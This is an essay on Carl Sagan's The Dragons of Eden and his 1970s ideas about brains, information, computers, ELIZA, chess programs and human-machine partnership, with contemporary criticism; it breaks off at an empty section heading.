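# Carl Sagan on computers and the future of intelligence in The Dragons of Eden (1977)

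## The book's account of how brains evolved

*The Dragons of Eden* (1977), by the American astronomer Carl Sagan, is a popular science book about the evolution of human intelligence. It draws on genetics, brain anatomy, animal behavior and myth, and it won the 1978 Pulitzer Prize for General Nonfiction. Most of the book concerns the past, but in the last two chapters Sagan turns to the future and treats computers as a further stage in the growth of intelligence. He bases these chapters on an account of the brain that he develops from the first pages.

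Sagan (1934–1996) grew up in a working-class neighborhood of Brooklyn (Morrison 2014, *Carl Sagan*). By the mid-1970s he was an astronomer at Cornell University, a scientist on the Viking missions to Mars and a well-known writer for general readers. The book grew out of a lecture he gave at the University of Toronto in November 1975, the first in a series named after Jacob Bronowski, who wrote and presented *The Ascent of Man*. In the introduction Sagan admits that he had some experimental training in biology but little in the anatomy or physiology of the brain, and that many of his ideas are speculative. The subject also interested him as an astronomer, because whether radio telescopes will pick up a message from another civilization depends on how readily evolution produces intelligence, and Earth is the only case available to study.

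### Mind as anatomy and physiology

Sagan's "fundamental premise" is that the workings of the brain, which people sometimes call mind, are a consequence of its anatomy and physiology, "and nothing more". He declines to discuss dualism, the view that a different kind of stuff inhabits the body and does the thinking, because he sees no evidence for it. His main argument is an analogy with genetics. Biologists once regarded heredity as the deepest secret of life, and then explained it through the chemistry of DNA, RNA and proteins. He expects the brain to be explained in a similar way, and adds that the failure so far to locate all the higher functions in the brain does not show that later anatomists will fail too.

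This premise is about brains, not machines, but it removes an objection that the later chapters would otherwise face. If thinking needed an immaterial soul, no engineer could produce it by putting parts together. In chapter 8 Sagan emphasizes how the parts are arranged, writing that consciousness and intelligence result from "'mere' matter sufficiently complexly arranged".

Sagan's premise that the mind is wholly physical allows for minds made of other material but does not show that they are possible. A materialist can accept the premise and still believe that the chemistry of living neurons does something no electronic switch can do. Sagan connects brains to machines by counting the information in genes, brains and computers in the same unit, which applies regardless of what the storage is made of.

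### Information in the genes

Sagan measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. He explains this with a guessing game. Written language needs about 64 characters, counting letters, numerals and punctuation. Six well-chosen questions can identify any one of them, because 2⁶ = 64, so a character carries six bits.

Sagan then measures the information in DNA in bits. DNA's "letters" are four kinds of nucleotide. He takes the DNA molecule in a typical human chromosome to have five billion nucleotide pairs and multiplies by four to get 20 billion bits. At six bits per character, that is about three billion letters of text, or 500 million words, which would fill two million printed pages, or some 4,000 volumes.

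Sagan's multiplication is wrong by the logic of his own guessing game. If identifying one of 64 characters takes six questions, identifying one of four nucleotides takes two, since 2² = 4. Sagan multiplied by four, the number of letters in the genetic alphabet, instead of by two, the number of questions. His starting figure is also wrong. Asimov Press' *How Much Information is in DNA?* puts the DNA in a woman's cell, counting both sets of chromosomes, at 12.12 billion bits, and a man's at slightly less. Sagan had attributed more than that to a single chromosome. Divided among 46 chromosomes, the modern total averages around 260 million bits each, so his figure is roughly 75 times too high for one chromosome, though it is less than twice the total for the whole set. Sagan had lowered his estimate by 1980, when *Cosmos*, as quoted by BizInt, put human heredity at five billion bits and a thousand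 volumes.

The mistake does little harm to Sagan's argument that genes ran out of room, because a smaller gene count makes that easier to show.

His first comparison between an organism and a machine comes at this point. The computers on the Viking probes carried a few million bits of instructions, which in his reckoning gave a probe slightly more "genetic information" than a bacterium and a good deal less than an alga. (For each group of organisms he uses the smallest amount of DNA found in it. Amphibian species differ enormously in their DNA, and he suspected that much of the excess was redundant or did nothing.)

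Sagan argues that copying errors limit how much DNA a species can carry. In large animals such as humans, about one sperm or egg cell in ten carries a new mutation, and nearly all mutations are harmful. More DNA would mean more errors in every generation, and several biologists had suggested that the rate was already close to what a species can tolerate. Genetic information also accumulates very slowly. An animal that needs more than some tens of billions of bits of information to survive therefore has to store the rest outside its genes, which in every animal except humans means almost entirely in the brain.

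### From synapses to bits

Sagan concludes that the brain stores memories at particular sites, with spare copies. Karl Lashley cut out large parts of the cortex of rats that had learned a maze, and the rats could still run it, which suggests that the brain stores the same memory in several places. Ralph Gerard taught hamsters a maze and then chilled them until he could detect no electrical activity in their brains. They still remembered the maze after warming up, though the cold should have erased the memory if it depended on a continuous pattern of current. Sagan needs a conclusion like this to estimate how much information a brain holds, because counting connections measures memory only if lasting physical structures in the brain store it.

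Sagan calculated the brain's capacity with a single multiplication, which he set out most plainly in "Can We Know the Universe?", an essay in *Broca's Brain* (1979). He took 10¹¹ neurons with about a thousand connections each, allowed one bit per connection, and got at most 10¹⁴ bits, or a hundred trillion. In *The Dragons of Eden* he had used ten billion neurons, which gives ten trillion bits. On either figure, the human brain can hold hundreds or thousands of times what he thought the genes hold.

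The weakest part of Sagan's estimate is the assumption of one bit per connection, which treats a synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another, as a switch that is either on or off. Researchers later reconstructed every synapse in a speck of hippocampus the size of a red blood cell. In the Kavli Foundation's *Memory Capacity of the Brain is 10 Times More Than Previously Thought*, Kristen Harris says they were "somewhat bewildered by the complexity and diversity" they found. A synapse with many distinguishable states can store several bits, which accounts for the tenfold increase in the title. Sagan's number of connections has held up better. Mensa's *The brain can store nearly 10 times more data than previously thought* gives the human brain more than 100 trillion synapses, in line with his 1979 product. But if the brain keeps spare copies of information, as Lashley's rat experiments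 suggest, it holds less distinct information than the raw count allows. It seems best to treat the result as an upper limit, accurate to within a factor of about ten.

Sagan compares the two counts to find when an animal's brain first held more information than its genes. He places this "symbolic turning point" among early reptiles, about 315 million years ago by the date in Athenarium's *Our bargain with nature*. The word "symbolic" fits, because nobody can count the synapses of an extinct reptile, and a lower estimate of the information in genes would, other things being equal, make the date earlier.

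### Information outside the body

The third store is what Sagan calls extrasomatic information, which is kept outside the body. Writing is the chief example, and it is only a few thousand years old. It matters to him because biological evolution is slow. A new species takes perhaps 100,000 years to emerge, and the human foot took about ten million to change from grasping to walking. People now alter their surroundings far faster than that, so only learning can keep pace. The blog post *Genes to brains to writing to books to libraries to internet* (2017) reproduces a passage of *Cosmos* in which he describes the library as "a communal memory stored neither in our genes nor in our brains".

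Computers belong in this third store, but they fit it awkwardly because, unlike books, they process information as well as keep it. Before computers, only brains had done this to any great extent, so Sagan compares the computer with the brain rather than the library.

In chapter 2, Sagan compares computers with the human brain on size and speed. He says a computer able to handle the information in a human brain would take up about ten thousand times the brain's volume. He puts the speed of computers at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ bits a second and the brain's peak rate at one ten-billionth of that, or one to ten million bits a second. At least one later copy of the passage has the year 1996 in brackets after the word "modern", so the first edition may not have given both figures in this form. The computer speed is hard to reconcile with the hardware of the 1970s. The Cray-1, the leading supercomputer of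 1976, could perform about 160 million operations a second on 64-bit numbers, or about ten billion bits a second, which is a millionth of the low end of Sagan's range for computers.

The brain is slow and its memory is small, yet it did many important tasks far better than the best computer of the time, so Sagan infers that its advantage must lie in how cleverly it is packaged and wired. This inference does not need exact figures, and it implies that bigger and faster machines might still fall short until somebody found the right way to organize them.

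### The triune brain

After discussing how much information the brain can store, Sagan turns to its structure, relying on Paul MacLean, who directed a laboratory of brain evolution and behavior at the National Institute of Mental Health. MacLean studied squirrel monkeys, whose males greet one another with a ritual display in which they bare their teeth, shriek and show an erect penis. When he damaged one small region deep in the forebrain, the monkeys stopped performing the display but continued many other behaviors, including sex and fighting. From such experiments he developed the theory of the triune brain, in which the human brain "amounts to three interconnected biological computers", each with its own intelligence and memory.

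Sagan describes a "neural chassis" of spinal cord, hindbrain and midbrain that keeps the heart and lungs working. Above it are three structures that control it. The R-complex, or reptilian complex, is several hundred million years old and plays a large part in aggression, territory, ritual and social rank. The limbic system, more than 150 million years old, generates strong emotion. The neocortex, the outer layer that Sagan links with reasoning, planning and language, is tens of millions of years old and makes up about 85 percent of the human brain.

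Sagan found this plausible because changing the basic machinery of a living thing usually kills it, so evolution often adds a new system and leaves the old one running. His example is red algae. They have pigments that absorb the green and yellow light that chlorophyll misses, but these pigments still pass the energy on to chlorophyll, which is too integral to the plant to remove. He thought the brain had evolved in the same way.

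Sagan hedges about the triune brain theory more than his later reputation suggests. He writes "if the triune brain is an accurate model", allows that each new layer changed the ones beneath it, and grants that different parts of the brain share control of many functions. But he also bases a good deal of his argument on the theory. In the chapter on dreams, he considers an explanation borrowed from computing, in which the sleeping brain clears a temporary store and moves some of its contents into long-term memory. He finds this persuasive but incomplete, because it does not account for the fear and the strange disguises in dreams. He attributes those to the R-complex, which he suggests is suppressed while we are awake and becomes active at night.

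According to the McGill Office for Science and Society's *You Do Not Have a Lizard Brain*, Sagan heard MacLean speak at a conference in 1971 and wrote to him about the likeness between MacLean's theory and Plato's divided soul. The article partly blames Sagan for the popular belief in a "lizard brain". In *Psycho-Physiology*, his review of the book for Commentary, the psychologist Richard Herrnstein already described the theory as inactive in the technical literature.

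Comparative neuroanatomy, the study of brains across species, raises objections to each level of the theory. The basal ganglia, which make up most of the supposed reptilian complex, did not begin with reptiles, since they are present in the earliest jawed fish, according to Scientific American's *Revenge of the Lizard Brain*. According to the McGill article, reptiles also have a limbic system, and every mammal has a neocortex, a modified form of something reptiles already had. Font, in *Reptiles*, reports that reptile brains have the same major subdivisions as those of other vertebrates and are larger than researchers used to think. Their larger size somewhat weakens Sagan's claim that mammals have 10 to 100 times the brain mass of reptiles of similar size.

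Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen (2020), in *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*, identify two errors: that evolution laid newer brain structures over older ones, and that the newer structures brought new and more complex mental abilities. They write that neurobiologists discredited both ideas long ago, though introductory psychology textbooks still teach them. In the alternative account, vertebrates share a common set of brain parts, which evolution enlarges, shrinks and rewires, much as it lengthened a snout into the elephant's trunk.

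Sagan cites some of the evidence against his own account. Near the start of the chapter on MacLean, he notes that fishlike animals of 500 million years ago had brains with recognizably the same general divisions as ours. He treats this early brain as the foundation on which evolution later built three more layers. The evidence fits at least as well with the view that the basic plan existed from early on and its proportions changed.

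MacLean's monkey experiments do not save his triune-brain theory. The lesion did abolish the display, but a region can be necessary for a ritual without being a reptilian remnant with its own mind. Critics also complained that MacLean designed his experiments to confirm the theory rather than test it.

### What the machine claims owe to MacLean

The rejection of the triune brain model leaves most of what Sagan says about computers unaffected. His premise about mind does not involve layers. His bit counts and his comparison of size and speed would be the same if the brain had one part or thirty. Even his inference about clever packaging needs only the observation that a small, slow organ outperformed a large, fast machine. A critic of these claims has to challenge either the counting or the step from stored bits to intelligence. The second is vulnerable because Sagan's totals measure only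 the amount of information, and he warns early in chapter 2 that amount and quality are different things.

In the closing chapters, Sagan expects intelligent machines to work in partnership with people. Brains did not evolve by adding one thinking organ on top of another, so evolution offers no precedent for treating a computer joined to the neocortex as the next stage. His forecast therefore has to be justified by what computers can do and what people want from them.

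Comparative anatomy does not support MacLean's separation of reason, which he assigns to a late-evolving layer of the brain, from aggression and the desire for rank. Emotion and reasoning both draw on densely interconnected regions all over the brain. If the separation were real, an engineer could copy only the late layer and build a machine that reasoned without those drives. Without it, how a reasoning machine would behave depends on the machine itself and can't be inferred from how vertebrates evolved.

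## What the closing chapters say about computers and intelligent machines

In chapter 8, "The Future Evolution of the Brain", Sagan asks how human intelligence could improve fast enough to deal with the problems of the 1970s. He does not expect the brain itself to change in time. The folded cortex already fills the skull, and for most of human history the width of the mother's pelvis limited the size of a baby's head. Caesarean births have relaxed that limit, but evolution would take far too long to use the extra room, and he thinks the brain is too complex for surgeons to improve soon. He therefore looks outside the brain, and names intelligent machines and richer learning environments for children as the most practicable additions.

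Some of the additions he imagines are implants. The neurophysiologist José Delgado had connected electrodes in chimpanzees' brains to computers by radio. Sagan expects doctors to soon have a small circuit that detects an epileptic seizure as it begins and stimulates the brain to stop it. He also hopes for implants that would make a person fluent in Basque or Urdu, or link several people by radio in a kind of telepathy, but he gives no date for these. Most of his discussion of computers is about ordinary machines with a keyboard and a screen.

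### Learning by play

In Pong, a ball bounces across a television screen and each player turns a dial to move a paddle into its path. Sagan thought that a player could gain "a deep intuitive understanding of the simplest Newtonian physics" (quoted in Hein, *Carl Sagan explains why Pong is good for you*). He thought Pong taught this better than billiards, because real balls spin and lose energy when they collide.

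Pong is a poor example of Newton's second law, on which Sagan says the game's lesson depends. Under that law, a force changes an object's motion in proportion to the force's strength. The ball in Pong moves in a straight line at a steady speed between bounces, with no force acting on it. When it hits a paddle, its new direction depends on which part of the paddle it hit, a rule Atari's engineer chose because it made the game more fun.

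Space War suits his argument much better. Steve Russell invented it at MIT in 1962, and Stewart Brand described its devotees in Rolling Stone (1972). Each side steers spaceships and fires missiles while a nearby body's gravity pulls on them with a force that falls off as the square of the distance, and a player who ignores gravity loses. The game lets students practice with orbits, which almost nobody gets to do in ordinary life.

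Sagan regarded the laws of physics as aids to memory, each a short formula that stands for many particular cases. Students usually learn the formula and see few of the cases. A computer can show them hundreds, and he thought people who would never become scientists might benefit most. He tied this to the two halves of the brain, describing the computer as a product of the analytical left hemisphere that trains the pattern-finding right, though his argument about formulas and cases does not depend on the hemispheres.

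Sagan's other examples come from places he knew or had visited. At Cornell, Donald Greenberg's system let an architect sketch contour lines and then turn, stretch or cut the solid on the screen. Students at Dartmouth College could learn the statistics of heredity in an hour at a terminal instead of spending a year breeding fruit flies. At the Lawrence Hall of Science in Berkeley, children rented time on terminals to play hangman, govern ancient Sumer through harvests and famines, or drive a Grand Prix car by typing in distances, speeds and accelerations.

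Sagan observed that people used and enjoyed these programs, but he cites no comparison between students who played and students who did not, so the idea that the programs taught physics is a hope. He still held that idea in 1983 when, according to GameSpot's *Ultimate Space Game Imagined 30 Years Ago by Carl Sagan*, he sketched a home video game meant to teach astronomy while being as exciting as the violent ones.

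### Chess and the slow brain

Sagan says very little about chess. He lists it with tic-tac-toe and checkers as games computers could play, to show how far they had come, and later adds that some checkers programs learned from experience and from other computers. In the Portuguese edition, he doesn't say how well computers played any of the three games. He describes what computers could do at the time and doesn't predict in either chapter when a program would beat the best human players.

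The observation was correct and, if anything, understated the machines' ability by grouping chess with tic-tac-toe, which a child can learn to play perfectly. Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, reports that chess programs regularly played at a good amateur level. Early in 1977, a Northwestern University program from the Chess 4 series won the Minnesota Open against experts and class A players, the two grades just below master.

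Strong players could still beat chess programs. In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess master, had bet a group of computer scientists that no program would defeat him in a match within ten years. The bet had about a year left when Sagan's book came out. Levy won it in 1978 by beating Chess 4.7 by 3½ points to 1½, though the program took one game.

The Northwestern programs worked mainly by search. They examined every legal move, every reply to it and so on to a set depth, scored the positions they reached, and chose the move that led to the best score if the opponent also played well. Even with shortcuts that skip hopeless lines, looking one half-move further multiplies the work by roughly six. According to Moravec, the computer that won in Minnesota was about 20 times as fast as those that earlier chess programs had used. That speed would let it search between one and two half-moves deeper.

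This bears on Sagan's view, repeated in chapter 8, that brains were still ahead because of their clever packaging and programming. There he credits natural selection for the programming, since animals with badly programmed brains tended to die before they could breed. He adds that signals in a computer travel at about the speed of light, a million times as fast as signals in nerves. His observation that brains led computers outside arithmetic was sound for 1977, but that cleverness explained the lead was his inference.

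Moravec, then at Stanford University, drew nearly the opposite inference from the same gap. He had been trying to make computers see, and he concluded that they were far too slow. The human optic nerve has about a million fibers, and the eye handles about ten images a second. He took the visual cortex to be about a thousand times as thick as the layer of nerve cells that carries out one simple operation on an image, such as picking out edges. So he estimated that the visual system performs about 10,000 such operations a second on a million-point picture. A PDP-10, the standard computer in his field, needed at least 160 seconds to perform one. That made it 1.6 million times too slow, a figure he cut to 100,000 to allow for work a computer could skip.

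Sagan and Moravec were measuring different things. Sagan compared the speed of a single signal, and in chapter 2 he had put the whole brain's peak rate at no more than ten million bits a second. By Moravec's figures, the optic nerve alone delivers about that much information before the cortex processes it, even at one bit per fiber per image. The brain makes up for its slow parts by running an enormous number of them at once. Although Moravec's calculation depends on a guess that the cortex computes as intensively as the retina, it includes this parallel work, which Sagan's comparison leaves out.

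If the brain's advantage lay in raw power rather than in its programming, falling computer prices would let machines close much of the gap. The Minnesota result is some evidence for this view, though only for chess, which has exact rules and requires no sight or hearing.

### When a machine seems intelligent

Sagan gives far more room to a conversation with a computer than to computer chess. Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT had written a program, usually known as ELIZA, that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a patient's statements back into questions. A human psychiatrist typed in his worries that a computer program would ruin the profession. When he raised the question of whether a computer could introduce a new topic, the machine printed that he seemed to be avoiding the subject of his parents.

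Sagan admired the timing and explained that the program was probably written to produce that line if several minutes passed without words such as "mother" or "father". He called it mechanical and inflexible, and did not think computers were ready for general use as therapists. But he asked whether a psychiatrist's replies might also be a set of learned responses, and he took the program as a sign that machine intelligence was arriving. He hoped that patient, widely available computer therapists would one day be competent for at least some problems.

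Sagan judges a machine's intelligence by the impression it makes on an unprejudiced person. He supports this test with an old story about a dog following its master's scent to a place where the road splits in three. The dog sniffs the left path, sniffs the middle one, then runs down the right one without sniffing. Montaigne concluded that the dog had reasoned by elimination. Thomas Aquinas had used the story to warn that an animal can appear intelligent without being so, but Sagan objects that Aquinas offered no satisfactory alternative explanation of the dog's behavior.

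That objection weakens Sagan's own example of Weizenbaum's program, because he himself gives a satisfactory alternative explanation for its behavior, a list of keywords and a clock. His second example is the Viking lander, whose computer had a memory of only 18,000 words but still reacted to some commands in ways its engineers could not foresee. He suggests that people say "only a computer" when they can predict the machine and start to wonder when they can't. This is a fair description of how people react to computers, but nobody considers the weather intelligent even though it is also hard to predict.

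The test reflects Sagan's view that consciousness and intelligence come from complexly arranged matter, which he considers a compliment to matter. This view is not an observation about computers or a forecast, and it does not specify which arrangement would produce an intelligent machine. It also covers both intelligence and consciousness, though a machine might have one without the other. A machine's behavior can be good evidence that it is intelligent, but it is much weaker evidence that the machine is conscious.

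Sagan warns against expecting human creativity, subtlety or wisdom from computers in the near future. He tells a story, which he considers probably invented, about an American senator at a demonstration of machine translation. The computer translates the senator's phrase, "out of sight, out of mind", into Chinese and back into English, and produces "invisible idiot". Sagan also thinks it would be folly to let the computers of his day make the most important decisions, and points to Vietnam. On complex questions, he argues, people would not supply all the relevant information, however intelligent the machine.

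### Partnership

In the chapter's clearest dated forecast, Sagan estimated that the world had about 200,000 digital computers and expected tens of millions within a decade, roughly a hundredfold increase. Within a generation, he thought, people would treat them as a natural or at least a commonplace part of life. He had some evidence from his own laboratory, which had bought a desk-sized computer for $4,900 in the late 1960s. In 1975 a hand-held one from the same manufacturer cost $145 and did everything the first could. The price had fallen by a factor of 34 in six or seven years, halving about every 15 months.

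Sagan had heard the objection that children who used calculators too early would never learn arithmetic. He answers with a myth from Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which the god Thoth presents his invention of writing to the king Thamus, who complains that people will stop using their memories and will seem wise without being so. Sagan grants that Thamus had a point, but notes that writing let people draw on Socrates and Newton rather than only on what they and those around them could remember. He believes people will come to judge computers as they judged writing, provided they survive long enough to use them wisely.

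The chapter ends with its most often cited forecast, that the next basic change in the structure of human intelligence will probably be a partnership between intelligent people and intelligent machines. Sagan doesn't say when this would happen, who would do what, or who would decide when the partners disagreed. Chapter 9, "Knowledge Is Our Destiny", comes closest to a working example. He and the astronomer Frank Drake had been using the Arecibo radio telescope to listen for signals from other civilizations on 1,008 frequencies at once, with changes possible every few seconds. No person could check such records by eye, so a computer sifted them, while people decided where to point the telescope and what would count as a message.

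Others writing in 1978 expected much more. In *Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's*, published in Time, the astronomer Robert Jastrow also predicted a partnership, combining machine reasoning with human intuition. He cited John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth and co-inventor of the programming language BASIC, who imagined a lasting union in which people supply computers with electricity and spare parts and neither can survive alone. Jastrow himself expected the partnership to be short, because machines would go on to surpass people. Moravec thought machines could match humans "perhaps by the next decade", once engineers had closed the millionfold gap in speed, and that cultural and technological evolution might then replace evolution based on DNA. He showed his arithmetic, so readers could check his date against the hardware. Sagan's forecast is the most cautious of the three and the hardest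 to prove wrong, since he never says when machines would equal people or whether they would stop there.

### Do machines continue the evolution of the brain?

Sagan supplies the material for an argument that computers are the next stage of evolution, though he never formally sets it out. In chapter 9 he says that the fossil record, especially casts of the insides of skulls, shows a progressive tendency toward intelligence. He finds this unsurprising because "smart organisms by and large survive better and leave more offspring than stupid ones". Together with his account of brains, writing and computers as stores of information that outpace the genes, this tendency makes the computer look like the natural successor in a series that began with the first nerve cells.

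Jastrow made a bolder version of this argument in his book *The Enchanted Loom*. He wrote of a "seemingly inexorable trend" and concluded that humanity was destined to have a more intelligent successor. In April 1982, a paleontologist attacked the argument in The New York Review of Books. The reviewer found it plausible that machines might one day match the mind, but objected to presenting them as the continuation of a biological trend. Natural selection works on living things that reproduce with errors and pass those errors on. "Computers do not breed," the reviewer wrote, so the direction of animal evolution implies nothing about the direction of industry.

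The reviewer also denied that there was a trend toward greater intelligence. Life is a bush with millions of branches, most animals are insects that have prospered without getting cleverer, and bacteria looked much the same after three billion years. People choose to call the one branch that led to humans the main direction because they belong to it. The review mentions work on body size that suggests another explanation. If the first members of a group are small, random change will produce some larger descendants because there is more room to grow than to shrink. The same could be true of brains, in which case the largest would get larger over time even if selection did not favor intelligence in general.

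This second objection applies to Sagan as well as Jastrow, and others have raised similar ones. A contributor to NASA's *Life In The Universe* says the idea of a trend leading up to the mammals is probably incorrect. Lineweaver (2007), in *Paleontological Tests*, argues that human-like intelligence is not a convergent feature of evolution, meaning that separate lineages do not tend to evolve it independently. Some evidence supports Sagan. Moravec points out that octopuses and birds developed clever behavior independently of mammals, and describes an octopus that worked out how to pull the cork from a bowl to reach the lobster inside. But problem-solving in several branches does not show a tendency toward radio telescopes, which have appeared in only one. The objection matters more for Sagan's hopes of hearing from other civilizations than for his claims about computers.

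Sagan could answer the first objection well by giving up the fossil evidence. His claim that people now store and process information much faster than genes can change doesn't depend on any trend among animals. Computers also don't need to breed to improve. Engineers copy a design, alter it, and keep the versions that work or sell, and Kemeny had already assigned the reproduction of computers to their human partners. Sagan later went further in a passage from *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), quoted in Stafforini's *intelligence explosion*, where he asks what will happen when smart machines can make smarter ones.

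But if people do the selecting, machines will develop in whatever direction people choose and pay for, which need not be toward general intelligence, let alone partnership. In that case, calling the computer a stage in evolution makes the forecast sound more impressive but provides no evidence for it.

Sagan was less sure of the trend than Jastrow. Right after describing it, he added that once a species has technology and the capacity to destroy itself, the advantage of intelligence "becomes more uncertain". At the time, two governments had enough nuclear weapons to destroy humanity. This is partly why he wanted so much to receive a message from another civilization. Even if nobody could decipher it, its arrival would prove that a species can acquire advanced technology and survive.

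## Reviews, the Pulitzer Prize and Sagan's NASA study, 1975 to 1980

Two years before *The Dragons of Eden*, Sagan wrote about intelligent machines in his essay "In Praise of Robots," which Natural History published in January 1975. Computers and People reprinted it that May, and Sagan later included it in *Broca's Brain* (1979). The essay already ends with a partnership between human and machine intelligence, but it has none of the book's theory about the brain and goes into more detail about what the machines would do.

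Commentators had argued that the Moon landings and the Skylab space station proved the need for astronauts. Sagan replied that they were comparing smart people with dumb machines, since nobody had asked what machines the thirty billion dollars spent on those programs could have bought. He rated the Viking lander about as intelligent as a dragonfly. He expected spacecraft computers to reach the level of a crocodile, then a squirrel and, in the "not very remote future", a dog. They needed this intelligence because a radio signal typically takes about twenty minutes to travel from Mars to Earth. A rover that signaled Earth for instructions at the edge of a steep slope would wait forty minutes for an answer, so it had to be able to stop or back away without help. He also imagined an operator in Manila whose movements controlled a machine at the bottom of the Mindanao Trench. He thought a household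 robot with the skills of a British butler was probably many decades off.

He also wrote more about chess than he would in the book. Several programs ranked in the middle range of serious tournament players, though none threatened the ten best players in the world. He noted that these programs sometimes surprised their programmers, even though every step they took was determined. Some philosophers had treated the unpredictability of human behavior as evidence of free will, and Sagan thought the chess programs showed why that argument fails.

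### Therapy in a telephone booth

ELIZA searches each sentence a user types for keywords and rearranges it by a fixed rule. For example, it can turn "I am" followed by any words into "How long have you been" followed by the same words. If it finds no keyword, it prints a generic remark or returns to something the user typed earlier.

Sagan reproduced, with small changes, the sample conversation from Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* (1966). The patient types that a boyfriend insisted on the visit, and later complains about a father. When the program asks what else the father brings to mind, the patient answers "bullies", and the program asks whether that has anything to do with the boyfriend. The program's rules suggest that "bullies" was not a keyword, so the program fell back on an earlier sentence. Sagan was tempted to call the reply perceptive. He knew it was preprogrammed, but he made the same comparison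 with human therapists that he would later make in the book.

Sagan then proposed a network of computer terminals, rather like large telephone booths, where anyone could talk to a therapist program for a few dollars a session. The program would be "attentive, tested, and largely non-directive", mostly encouraging patients to talk rather than telling them what to do. More and more people seemed to need counseling, and time-sharing already let many users work on one computer at once. He admitted that no existing program was good enough, though he thought the same of some human therapists. He thought the most important remaining problem was probably keeping the conversations confidential.

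Weizenbaum rejected the idea in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In a passage that Fjeldsted quotes in a Danish manual for a later version of ELIZA, he argues that a therapist has to share the patient's experience of a problem and understand it largely through empathy. He was shocked that Kenneth Colby, a practicing psychiatrist, wanted to replace this with "pure technique". The objection applies equally to Sagan's booths, since a program that rearranges sentences doesn't share the patient's experience.

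John McCarthy, a leading machine intelligence researcher at Stanford, reviewed Weizenbaum's book and saw no objection to computer therapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, answered that lobotomy also "cures" some mental disorders, and asked what the patient loses. He pointed to surgeons who, after years of treating patients as objects to cut and sew, come to see everyone that way, including themselves. He feared that computer therapy would teach patients to see themselves as objects too. He saw no way to set a limit on how intelligent a computer could become, but thought its intelligence would remain alien in some human matters because it would learn from a different kind of experience.

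He also worried about how easily people fooled themselves. In 1976 he wrote that very short exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*. This is another problem for the test of intelligence in *The Dragons of Eden*, which relies on people's impressions.

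Colby disputed Weizenbaum's account. According to the Computer History Museum's *The Promise of the Doctor Program*, he said that he had given his own program, Doctor, real, if primitive, psychiatric skills and was trying to make it useful, while Weizenbaum had done nothing to improve a toy.

Sagan's condition that the programs be tested answers part of Weizenbaum's objection. A trial could measure whether patients felt less depressed and whether they had begun to think of themselves as machines. It could not easily measure the effect on a whole culture, which Weizenbaum cared about at least as much. Sagan's own essay gives that worry some support, since he praises each human being in it as a "superbly constructed, astonishingly compact, self-ambulatory computer".

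Sagan and Weizenbaum were closer on principle than their quarrel over therapy suggests. The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?* quotes Weizenbaum's rule that people should not give computers "tasks that demand wisdom" while nobody knows how to make computers wise. In *The Dragons of Eden*, Sagan likewise thought it would be folly to leave the most important decisions to the computers of his day. They disagreed about whether listening to an unhappy person demands wisdom. Sagan seems to have thought that much of it was routine, and he repeated his hope for computer therapists in the book.

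Weizenbaum and Sagan also both feared what governments might do with the technology. Weizenbaum expected large organizations to use speech recognition for snooping. Sagan described a "nightmare world" of central files on every citizen, robot police, robot judges and automated battlefields. He thought avoiding it would take a wholesale restructuring of political institutions, though he didn't describe the new ones.

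### What the reviewers argued about

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin reviewed *The Dragons of Eden* in The New York Review of Books in June 1977. He welcomed Sagan as a true "natural philosopher", someone who tries to fit human history into the history of the universe. He complained that public discussion of science had been mostly about its technological products for about fifteen years, and he was glad to see a scientist return to the older question of humanity's place in nature. He also thought Sagan's account of the older parts of the brain was subtler than that of writers such as Arthur Koestler, who treated those parts as crude sources of emotion that the neocortex barely controls.

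Toulmin mainly criticized Sagan for leaning too far toward treating genetics as a branch of chemistry. Natural selection acts on whole organisms, and among humans it acts on groups that have tools, languages and customs. A group with better tools may outlive its neighbors, and its genes survive with it. Culture therefore helps determine which genes people have. Sagan had quoted the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn making a similar point, that much of human anatomy evolved after people began using tools, but Toulmin thought Sagan had not given it enough weight.

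Toulmin did not apply this to computers, but it affects Sagan's argument that computers belong in a series with genes, brains and libraries. If Toulmin is right, tools and bodies have shaped each other since long before writing. That gives the idea of a partnership with machines a better precedent than the triune brain does, because people would be adapting to their own inventions, as their ancestors did. It does not support Sagan's timing, though, because those earlier changes in anatomy took far longer than the single generation in which he expected people to get used to computers.

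Richard Herrnstein's review in Commentary was much less friendly. Besides attacking the triune brain, he argued that people have always explained the mind by comparing it to the machines of their time. Descartes, who lived when pneumatic toys were fashionable in France, thought that "animal spirits" blew down hollow nerves to move the muscles. Scientists of the early twentieth century preferred the telephone switchboard. Sagan compared one half of the brain to a digital computer and the other to an analog one, and Herrnstein saw no reason to expect this comparison to last longer than the others. He thought it was already a little out of date, since some researchers were considering chemical machines and holographic computers as models.

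The history is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that every comparison is equally bad. Herrnstein allowed that the brain is closer to a computer than to a pneumatic pump. His argument also concerns what computers can tell us about brains, not what computers can do. A machine could play chess or plan a route across Mars without working like a brain.

Herrnstein's second complaint was that Sagan had written a popular psychology book with almost no psychology in it. Apart from a discussion of language in chimpanzees, he found little but anatomy and intuition. Psychologists were measuring the speed of thought, the information in mental images and the conditions under which people learn, and Sagan used none of this research. Herrnstein concluded that Sagan asked his readers to change their minds about "almost nothing".

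Herrnstein was defending his own profession, but his complaint also applies to a chapter he did not discuss, because studies of learning were the obvious place to look for evidence that computer games teach physics.

Neither reviewer discusses Sagan's forecasts about machines. Both review the book at length as a work about evolution and the brain. Herrnstein, a psychologist, mentions computers only as a model of the brain. Toulmin, a philosopher, discusses the end of the book, including Sagan's hope of contact with other civilizations and his remarks on abortion and the definition of death, which Toulmin thought an editor should have cut, but he doesn't discuss the computers. Two reviews are too few to show that critics in general ignored the chapters about computers.

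The book won the Pulitzer Prize in 1978, but it is mostly about the past, so the prize is weak evidence of whether the judges found the chapters on machines convincing. By then Sagan was leading a group that had to make practical recommendations on the same subject.

### The NASA study group

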